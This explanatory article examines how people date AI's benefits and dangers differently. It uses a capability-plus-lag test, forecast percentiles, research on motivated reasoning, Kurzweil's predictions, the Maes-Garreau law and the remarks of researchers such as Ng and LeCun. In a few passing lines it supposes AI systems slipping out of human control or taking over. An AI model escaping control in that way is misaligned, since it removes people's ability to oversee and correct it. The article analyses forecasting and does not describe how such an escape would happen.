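# Selective use of AI timelines when weighing benefits against risks

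## What it means to date AI's benefits and dangers selectively

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on when people expect it to cure diseases or speed up economic growth, and when, if ever, they expect it to become dangerous. Suppose Ruth expects AI to deliver cures for most cancers by 2032 and says dangerous AI is not a worry for this century. Colin expects an AI catastrophe by 2030 and thinks any cures are decades off. Ruth sees little reason to slow AI down and Colin sees little reason not to, mostly because of the dates they assume.

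Either of them could be right, but each expects the same technology to produce one effect soon and the other much later. Such a gap can be justified if the two effects require different abilities, or if one takes longer to follow once the abilities exist. If neither explains the difference, the timeline is selective. That is a reason to look for motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it, usually by testing unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. But the mismatch does not prove motivated reasoning, let alone bad faith.

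### The words that carry the dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some ability or have some effect. People usually give a single year, but probabilities spread over several dates are better because they show how unsure the forecaster is.

Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Neither term has a settled boundary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and checks for it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a person can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes these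 definitions and others. It objects to Hassabis's partly because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as moving around. A machine could meet one definition years before another, so two people who agree on every fact may still name different years for AGI.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers at the bottom can plan sensibly around the cloud, but once they are in the thickening mist, they cannot say at which step they entered it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has entered the cloud.

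A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein shapes. Today's chatbots are not narrow, but many people would not call them AGI either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review initiated by a group of governments, calls them general-purpose AI and adds that narrow AI can also matter for safety. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many classes of molecule, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks. Because the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry, a speaker who says that cures need only narrow AI still has to say what the system would do.

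### Capability date plus lag

Before AI can have an effect in the world, it has to become able to do what the effect requires. The date when that happens is the capability date. Then comes a lag, which trials, adoption, repairs or an attacker's preparations take up. So:

date of an effect = capability date + lag

gap between a danger and a benefit = (difference in capability dates) + (difference in lags)

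Each difference is the danger's figure minus the benefit's, so a negative gap means that the danger comes first. The numbers below are invented.

| Effect | Capability date | Lag | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic in hospitals | 2028 | 10 years | 2038 |
| Cyberattack that blacks out a region | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| Ruth's cancer cures | 2027 | 5 years | 2032 |
| Ruth's dangerous AI, on generous assumptions | 2037 | 10 years | 2047 |

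Someone can expect the blackout eight years before the antibiotic without being an alarmist. They expect AI to gain the ability needed for the attack in 2029, a year after the ability needed for the antibiotic. But they expect the attack one year later, while the antibiotic needs ten years of trials, approval and manufacture. The gap is therefore (2029 − 2028) + (1 − 10) = −8 years.

Ruth does worse. To get cures by 2032, she already assumes they pass through medicine very quickly, five years after AI makes them possible in 2027. Even if dangerous AI takes ten years longer to arrive, until 2037, and then another ten years to do its damage, that explains a gap of only (2037 − 2027) + (10 − 5) = 15 years. But "not this century" means 2101 at the earliest, which is 69 years after her cures, so 54 years remain unexplained. Colin's gap has a smaller unexplained part. If he means cures in 2060,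 they come 30 years after his catastrophe. If the cures need two more years of AI progress than the catastrophe does, and then take 12 years to arrive while the catastrophe takes one, he can explain 13 of the 30 years, but not the other 17.

The test's weakness is that whoever fills in the numbers can choose them to fit the conclusion they want. But it makes the numbers explicit, so readers can compare each one with the relevant evidence. Test results for AI systems are evidence about a capability date, while records from regulators, hospitals and security teams are evidence about a lag.

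The 54 unexplained years also don't show that Ruth has no explanation, since she may just not have given it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI's risks made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Where optimists and pessimists about existential risk (human extinction or something as final) contradicted one another, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and only 11% were about what is desirable. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and the models had to infer the unstated premises. Still, it makes sense to ask for the missing premise before suspecting a motive.

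### Good reasons for different dates

Some effects of AI require less capability than others. A system can predict how a protein folds, and so speed up the search for a drug, without being able to plan or deceive anyone. Someone who expects benefits of that sort soon and a takeover by superintelligence late is simply expecting different capabilities at different times. Harms can also come before benefits, since a convincing scam takes less ability than a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, lists scams and fraud among the harms already well documented and says that AI systems at that time could not bring about a loss of control. A comparison of timelines therefore needs to specify which dangers it means as well as which benefits.

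This reason is weaker when the benefit requires general ability. The same report notes that systems that write working code also help people write malware, and that systems that summarise research might help an attacker plan. An AI that could run a whole programme of cancer research, choosing the questions and designing the experiments, would have many of the abilities a weapons-maker wants. Ruth has to say whether her 2032 date depends on an AI like that or only on a protein predictor. If it depends on an AI like that, the dates for the beneficial and dangerous capabilities are close together.

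Institutions can delay one effect without delaying the other. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, while a criminal needs no one's permission. This is usually Colin's best argument. But attackers face delays too. A biological weapon takes materials as well as instructions, and the 2026 report found it hard to assess how far such barriers still hold people back. Defenders are also slowed by more than institutions, since developers must test a software fix before releasing it, as Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing*. A bad fix can do damage, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports. Attackers can exploit the original flaw while developers test the fix.

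Safeguards can postpone a danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the leading models and its spread to everyone. The buffer exists because leading models start out expensive and private, but it closes as the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. Toner says that a job that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Mythos, its best model for finding software flaws, only to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their own code first.

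Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lag the frontier by about eight months. A comparison of AI's benefits and dangers can fairly count a delay in the dangers of eight months, or Toner's couple of years, but not half a century unless people use the time to build lasting defences. Some of this delay cancels out because keeping a model from attackers also keeps it from most researchers and hospitals, which delays the benefits too. Toner also confines the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that slip out of control.

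If Ruth expects the danger to come late because she thinks safeguards will hold, her late date depends on having those safeguards, so she cannot cite it as a reason to do without them.

### Quoting different parts of one forecast

A speaker can also give two different dates by taking them from different parts of the same forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. January 2030 is the median, and June 2027 is in the early tail, the early and unlikely part of the forecast. Lifland could cite any of these dates without changing the forecast.

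A planner may properly use the early tail of a forecast for a danger and the median for a benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the ability has arrived by some date, *c* the cost of being ready by then, and *s* the value of being ready if it has arrived. Preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*s*. Suppose, for illustration, that the automated coder made both a danger and a benefit possible at once. Preparing for the danger costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, and Lifland's 10% by June 2027 is well above that. Preparing to use the benefit also costs 1 but gains only 2.5, so it is worthwhile only above 40%, which Lifland's forecast has not reached by June 2027 but has passed by its median, January 2030. The planner can therefore consistently use two dates from the same forecast, two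 and a half years apart.

Ord's Forethought essay gives a more everyday version, in which a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. An eruption is unlikely, but it would still be irresponsible for the mayor to plan as if there won't be one. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". People who say AI could transform the world within a few years may hold the same forecast as people who say 10 to 20 years is more likely.

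*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes the arrival of superhuman AI period by period. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In a lopsided forecast, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then.

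An honest planner says which part of the forecast they are using. A speaker can mislead by presenting an early date for the benefit and a late date for the danger as if both were the expected dates, or by saying the benefit "could be here by 2027" while the danger "may not come before 2070". A large enough benefit can justify planning for its early arrival even if that is unlikely, as start-up investors do, and so can a large enough danger. Asking for the same percentile on both sides, such as the dates by which the cures and the catastrophe each have a 10% chance of arriving, usually resolves the confusion.

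### Conditional dates, and "never"

"Within ten years of AGI" is a conditional date because it counts from another event. Readers can't compare it with a calendar date such as "by 2030" until the speaker says when AGI will come. A speaker makes a mistake by promising cures within ten years of AGI and then dismissing the danger because AGI is decades away. If AGI arrives in 2060, those cures may not arrive until 2070.

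Some forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who expects governments to impose a slowdown has to add time to these forecasts. Colin may likewise expect no cures for decades only because he thinks the catastrophe will leave nobody to run the trials. That view is consistent, but it doesn't show how fast medicine can move. Anyone weighing benefits against risks needs to know when the cures would come without the catastrophe.

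Forecasts also need to distinguish "late" from "never". "Not this century" is a vague date, and fast progress should bring it forward. "Never" means that something cannot or will not happen, which is different from even a very long delay. The two are easily confused in speech. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 40% chance of happening by 2040 and a 60% chance of never happening. That person has no median date for the disaster, because its cumulative probability never reaches 50%, and can truthfully say "I don't expect it this century". Listeners will think the disaster is remote, even though the speaker gives it a 40% chance of happening within fourteen years.

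### Signs of motivated reasoning that others can check

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a classic review of the psychology, that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish affects which memories and rules they look for while building that case. They keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, called an "illusion of objectivity". The finished argument can therefore look respectable, and the person making it may not have noticed that the wish influenced it.

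*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, by the psychologists Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, starts from the idea that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. A questionnaire sorted 44 Cornell students into those with strong, changeable emotions and those without. The students then read a hypothesis that everyone of one emotional type in a study had died early, and chose two of four cards to turn over to test it. The correct pair includes a card that most people overlook, the one for a person who died late, since that person could refute the hypothesis. Of the students whose own type was said to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the rest. The threatened students reasoned better because they were looking for an exception. Other experiments are needed to show whether wishes also affect forecast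 dates, but this result suggests looking hardest at the date a speaker would like to be true, because the speaker has probably questioned it least.

With AI, the double standard often means applying a bottleneck to only the benefits or only the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that shortages of data or energy could slow AI down before 2030. A speaker who expects scarce electricity to hold back dangerous AI for decades should expect it to hold back the AI that finds cures too. Clinical trials are different because they delay drugs but not attacks.

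Another sign is a date that changes with the audience, as when a speaker tells investors that AGI is five years away and tells legislators that it is decades away. The comparison is fair only if the speaker meant the same ability and the same part of the forecast, such as the median, both times. Changing a date is not a fault in itself, and outsiders can check the change if the forecaster gives specific reasons for it. For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They listed the reasons, including results from newly tested models and a shorter estimated doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can handle.

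New evidence should move every date that depends on it. If a model turns out to be better at biology than anyone expected, and Ruth brings her date for cures forward but not her date for the danger of engineered diseases, she should explain why. She may have a good reason. In autumn 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's finding bears only on the automation of AI research. The further step to superintelligence might require data from other fields, which METR's finding didn't cover. Tadepalli may be wrong, but the objection identifies the specific step that the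 evidence doesn't address, and anyone who moves only some of their dates should do at least that.

### Why a motive does not make a forecast false

Even a clear double standard can have an innocent explanation. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people mostly already believe what they want to be true, so an observer who sees them go easy on a claim cannot tell whether the wish or the belief is responsible. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is reasonable to examine a surprising claim more closely than an expected one. Ruth may have spent years watching predictions of machine takeover fail, and may demand more evidence for the next one for that reason alone.

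Motives are also too easy to find. An AI company gains if investors think powerful AI is near and if regulators think it is harmless. A critic gains attention from alarm. Nearly anybody could have a motive to lean in either direction, but the motive doesn't make their forecast more or less accurate. Ruth's 54 years, for example, would be just as meaningless if she had no financial stake.

People with an obvious interest can turn out to be nearly right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most to sell, were only slightly too optimistic. A listener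 who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But Todd scored only forecasts of AI capabilities, and the date of a benefit or danger also depends on other things, such as how long a drug trial takes or how long a safeguard will last. The leaders' good record on capabilities does not show that they can judge those too.

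## Ray Kurzweil's dates, and whether wishes move forecasts

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has been predicting dates for AI and its benefits since the 1990s, and some of those dates have now passed. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that nobody could tell it from a person in a text conversation. In 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near* and the questions and answers that accompanied it, he forecast human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and a "singularity" in 2045, by which he means the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that unaided people can't keep up.

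Kurzweil has kept both dates, and the earlier one has held up well. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of a 2024 sequel to the book, he recalls a Stanford conference about the 1999 prediction, where 80% of attendees thought human-level AI would take at least a century. By 2024, he told the radio programme Science Friday, most people were naming dates before 2029. Judging by the autumn 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues, human-level AI may even arrive before 2029.

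His dates for longer life have been less accurate. Most of them concern "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. People could still die in accidents or from infections. In *Reprogramming Biology*, a July 2006 essay for Scientific American, Kurzweil expected medicine to pass that point within 15 years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical book excerpt that shares its title with an essay by Dario Amodei, reports that he said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. His statements from 2024 put escape velocity at 2029, at 2030 or somewhere between 2029 and 2035, with the early dates for people who are diligent about their health. In an October 2025 lecture, he said "roughly 2032", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his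 optimism in tech progress* (2025).

| Year of forecast | What Kurzweil expected | Date | Kurzweil's age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Escape velocity | by 2021 | 73 |
| 2009 | Own biological age back to 40 | by 2024 | 76 |
| 2024 | Escape velocity for the diligent | 2029–2035 | 81–87 |
| 2025 | Escape velocity | about 2032 | 84 |

The 2006 forecast failed by Kurzweil's own account. In 2024 he estimated that a diligent person was regaining at most four months of life expectancy for each year lived, a third of what escape velocity requires. But his predicted date has got closer, from 15 years away in 2006 to about seven in 2025, because it slipped only about 11 years in 19 years.

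The singularity date came from a calculation, which makes it easier to check. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that Kurzweil mostly extrapolated the falling price of computing and then guessed how much computing it would take to disrupt human society. The price has fallen more slowly than he expected. In 2005 he thought that by 2020 $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. His 2024 figure works out to half a quadrillion, which is less than a tenth of the forecast even after allowing for inflation. At the 16-month doubling time he now uses, reaching the forecast level would take another five or six years.

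Kurzweil nevertheless writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". That is fair for human-level AI, which seems to be arriving on time or early regardless of the price of computing. It is less clear why he should keep 2045 as the date for the Singularity despite a slower trend.

### What Kurzweil says about danger, and when

Despite his optimism, Kurzweil mostly doesn't place the dangers far in the future. In 2005 he said that the existential threat from engineered viruses "exists right now", while biotechnology would only reach its peak, and overcome most major diseases, in the 2010s. He dated the danger five to 15 years before the benefit. The test of capability plus lag can explain that gap, because a terrorist can release a virus without the clinical trials that a new treatment needs.

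He similarly expected nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, to mature in the 2020s and extend life further. In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006), he expected machines that copy themselves without limit to become a danger in the late 2020s.

Kurzweil also discussed benefits and dangers together in his later statements. He told Fortune in 2017 that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all "potentially existential risks", though he thought technology had so far helped people more than it had hurt them. In his 2024 book, he expects cures and serious misuse in the same decade, and he expects the 2030s to increase "both the promise and the peril". He writes that people's survival is in question if they handle the transition badly.

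Rogue AI is the exception, since Kurzweil gives it no date of its own. His optimism about it depends on safeguards. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to defend people against viruses, and AI to defend them against nanotechnology. Asked what would defend them against a "pathological AI", he said it would have to be a more intelligent AI. The interviewer compared this to the story of a world resting on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil referred to a fuller strategy in his book, but *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a critical review, quotes his concession there that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable" against dangerous AI of human level or above.

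More recently Kurzweil has stressed that people will merge with AI, so that it becomes an extension of them rather than a competitor. But he expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, while the tiny robots that are to connect brains to computers arrive in the late 2030s. For most of a decade, then, AI would be more intelligent than people who had not yet merged with it. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that the singularity is "where we no longer have control of AI", and he looks forward to it because he expects to be part of the AI by then. On Kurzweil's timeline, anyone who doubts that the merger will happen in time, or at all, has good reason to worry about the 2030s.

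Kurzweil's best defence is that he never uses a late date for danger as a reason to go ahead, so Ruth can't claim him as an ally on dates. He argues that giving up these technologies would drive them underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to build defences. That argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the dangers being far off. He also asked for more spending on such defences, and told Congress that the United States needed a crash programme to respond quickly to new viruses.

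### Three years from human-level AI to escape velocity

Kurzweil's forecast is weaker on how long the benefit will take to follow. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and longevity escape velocity in 2032, that leaves three years to develop the necessary therapies. He has allowed more time before. In an undated interview quoted in *An Interview with Ray Kurzweil*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, he expected scientists to produce a mouse that doesn't age within 10 years, and human therapies to follow five to 10 years later. If AI made such a mouse possible in 2029, the same lag would put human therapies between 2034 and 2039, when Kurzweil would be 86 to 91. The blogger thought even the original schedule was too optimistic, because regulation and the length of business cycles delay new therapies after the research is done.

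In the MIT lecture Kurzweil proposed to remove most of this lag by replacing human trials with simulated "digital trials". He often cites Moderna's Covid vaccine, whose genetic sequence the company settled on in two days. But testing the vaccine in people and getting it authorised took most of 2020, even in an emergency, with everyone involved hurrying. A simulation can replace that step only once regulators trust it, and they would presumably want to compare it with real trials first.

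Most attempts to slow or reverse ageing are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, according to Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, and many of them target particular diseases of old age. Kurzweil can reply that escape velocity requires only that many smaller gains, some from drugs already in trials, add up to 12 months of life expectancy a year for people who look after themselves, rather than a cure for ageing. This is reasonable, but the gains would still have to triple in about eight years from his 2024 estimate.

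### The Maes-Garreau claim

Kurzweil has been open about wanting to live long enough to benefit from the technologies he predicts. In an interview for *Mavericks of Medicine*, he told David Jay Brown that his interest in life extension probably began with his father's illness, which started when Kurzweil was 15 and ended in his father's death seven years later. At 56, he told the American Foundation for the Blind that powerful biotechnology was ten years away, and that this mattered particularly for "baby boomers like myself". It is reasonable to ask whether this wish has influenced his predicted dates.

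Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had wondered the same about some of her colleagues, who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected public predictions of when this would become possible and plotted them against the year each predictor would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched for all of them. Maes didn't publish the analysis or keep the data.

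In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned the observation into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true and still be within the predictor's lifetime. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

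Kelly's law is much looser than what Maes reported. Maes found that predicted dates bunched at the end of people's lives, which would be hard to explain without a wish. Kelly's law counts any date before death, so a 25-year-old who expects the singularity in 40 years satisfies it, as would almost any young person who expects it at all. The assumed lifespan also matters. Kurzweil was born in 1948, a year that Honigmann's Spectator review connects to his sense of urgency. His predicted date of 2045 is 27 years after he reached Maes's cutoff of 70, but three years before he will reach Kelly's cutoff of 100.

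Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve a wish to be saved. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they tend to place future technologies within the period they can imagine.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim on a larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers had searched the literature and assembled a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which they put the chance at 50% if they gave probabilities.

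Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they compared the predicted year of AI's arrival with the expected year of death. If Maes was right, the differences should have clustered around zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero. If the differences had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 17% would have fallen in that range by chance. They concluded that the data did not support the law.

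AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reached the same result with another method and a later version of the data. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in the year they died, each extra year of age would take a year off the predicted wait, and the correlation between age and wait would be close to −1. The actual correlation was practically zero, at −0.017.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, with 34 of the 95 timelines putting AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. They mention a cynical explanation, that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant now but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's current career. The pattern is only weak evidence of that motive, because people may also say "about twenty years" when they have no idea. Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016)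 showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. The count here covers all 95 predictions together, so it doesn't depend on the faulty division between the two groups.

The test looked for dates that clustered around forecasters' deaths, so it could not detect every kind of wishful thinking. If everyone who hoped for AI brought their date forward by ten years, regardless of age, their dates would be biased but wouldn't cluster in this way. The test also didn't measure whether people favour dates that fall comfortably within their lifetimes.

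It may also have used the wrong predictions. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI alone would not save anyone from dying, whereas the singularity or a way to copy minds might. The law could therefore hold for predictions of those events even if it fails for human-level AI. The database did not isolate predictions of this kind, which include Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity.

The database's biggest limitation for studying selective timelines is that it recorded when people expected AI, but not when they expected its benefits and its dangers. A direct test would need both dates from the same people. As a step in that direction, AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Even a strong correlation would have more than one explanation. Someone who thinks intelligence is simple to engineer might, for that reason alone, expect AI to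 be both early and easy to control.

### Liking a technology and wanting an outcome

Experiments on other subjects show how a mismatch could arise without anyone intending it. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who judged a technology to be more beneficial tended to judge it less risky. There is no general reason why useful technologies should be safe. If anything, people put up with dangerous ones mainly when they are useful. Alhakami and Slovic found the pattern was tied to how favourably a person viewed the technology overall, as if people based both answers on one general feeling.

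Melissa Finucane and colleagues, including Alhakami and Slovic, tested that explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, some participants had to rate risks and benefits under time pressure. Hurried people have less chance to analyse and should rely more on feeling, so the link between high benefit and low risk should strengthen, and it did. In the other experiment, participants read that either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives were high or low. Reading about benefits tended to change their view of the risks, and vice versa. For example, participants who read that nuclear power had high benefits tended to see its risks as lower, although the text gave no information about risks.

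These experiments measured how large people thought the risks and benefits were, not when they expected them to arrive, so applying the results to dates takes an extra step. But someone who feels warmly about AI could plausibly place its benefits soon and its dangers far off, and someone who feels coldly about it could do the reverse. That would explain both Ruth and Colin without either being dishonest. Kurzweil doesn't fit the pattern, at least on viruses and nanotechnology, because he is enthusiastic about the technologies involved and still dates their dangers early.

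Wanting something is different from liking it, and the evidence that wanting distorts forecasts is weaker than most people would guess. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) and found the clearest support in a simple card game. Experimenters tell participants what share of a deck is marked and ask them to predict whether the next card will be marked. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would cost them money. Outside that game, the results were mixed.

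Windschitl, Krizan and two colleagues followed this up in 2010 with five experiments. They found that people were often realistic about how likely an outcome was, but when they had to make what felt like an arbitrary guess, their guesses leaned towards the outcome they wanted. A single year for AGI is often such a guess. Asking forecasters for probabilities over several dates may therefore reduce the influence of their wishes, as well as show how unsure they are. But players of the card game know the odds, and nobody knows the odds for AI in 2045, so wishes might influence AI forecasts much more than they influenced guesses in the laboratory.

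### How far a date reveals a wish

Forecasters can have incentives to predict early dates other than the hope of living longer. In a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that short timelines bring AI organisations money and attention, whether or not the timelines are true. Her example was an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders therefore could not check or refute those reasons.

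The essay's complaint about secrecy is a good one, because a forecast deserves little weight from people who can't see the reasons for it. But its warning that timelines were too short has held up poorly, since many serious forecasts are now earlier than 2039, twenty years after 2019. The incentive was probably real, but the people who had it were still closer to the truth than most of the public.

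This incentive also doesn't explain a selective timeline by itself. A start-up raising money to cure cancer and a charity raising money to prevent a catastrophe both gain if powerful AI seems near. The incentive encourages both to predict an earlier date for powerful AI, which moves the benefits and the dangers forward together. A speaker who dates them decades apart, as Ruth does, needs some further reason.

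A single date reveals very little about what its author wants. Kurzweil surely wanted escape velocity by 2021 and human-level AI by 2029, and the first forecast failed while the second looks sound. A wish becomes a more plausible explanation when a forecaster keeps moving a hoped-for date to stay just within their own lifetime, or relies on an assumption for a welcome date that they would not accept for an unwelcome one. Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity have moved from his seventies to his eighties, which fits the first pattern a little, but anyone who corrected an overly optimistic forecast would leave the same record. For the second pattern, the assumption to examine is that simulations will replace human trials within a few years, because escape velocity in 2032 is very hard to defend without it and a man born in 1948 has an obvious reason to want it to be true. Whether it is true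 depends on how well the simulations predict what happens in patients, which researchers can measure without knowing Kurzweil's motives.

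## AI researchers who put dangerous AI far in the future, 2014 to 2017

Kurzweil mostly expected AI's benefits and dangers within a few years of each other, but some of the best-known AI researchers placed them decades or even centuries apart. They were responding to warnings that began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI far more capable than people could be disastrous for them. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave similar warnings. Many people who built AI for a living thought these warnings were absurdly early.

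### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was by then chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, the journalist asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He gave the example of translation programs, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

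Ng then said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overcrowding on Mars might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively now. Evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, adding "I don't know".

Ng claimed both that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. The second claim could be true even if the danger were only 20 years away, but the short version of the remark, which he repeated for years, mostly conveys that the danger is remote. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer he wrote on Quora, he added that people "haven't even landed on the planet yet" and that leaders were misallocating resources to fight a "phantom".

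*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. According to that reply, a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

### What the sceptics promised, and by when

Ng's dates for the benefits were much nearer. Addady reported in *Chinese Tech Giant Baidu to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the U.S.* (2016) that Baidu wanted a driverless shuttle running on public roads in China before 2019. According to the blog Driverless Future, Ng expected a large number of driverless buses by early 2019 and mass production to be well under way by 2021. Baidu's finance chief gave Fortune (2016) much the same schedule as a company goal. In a Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) wrote up, Ng said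 he could hardly think of an industry that AI wouldn't transform "in the next several years", but that the danger, sentient AI, might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all.

He expected other dangers sooner, though. He told a conference in March 2016 that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years", as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). He suggested that governments pay displaced workers to study, and a year later he complained that talk of evil robots was distracting people from job losses.

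Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, ran Facebook's AI research. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he promised "immediate benefits" such as better medicine and fewer traffic accidents. In a February 2016 Facebook post, he wrote that cars would soon drive themselves better than their owners could, but that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He offered this timeline as an objection to people who worried about AI, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that Bostrom and others who worried had been saying "decades" all along.

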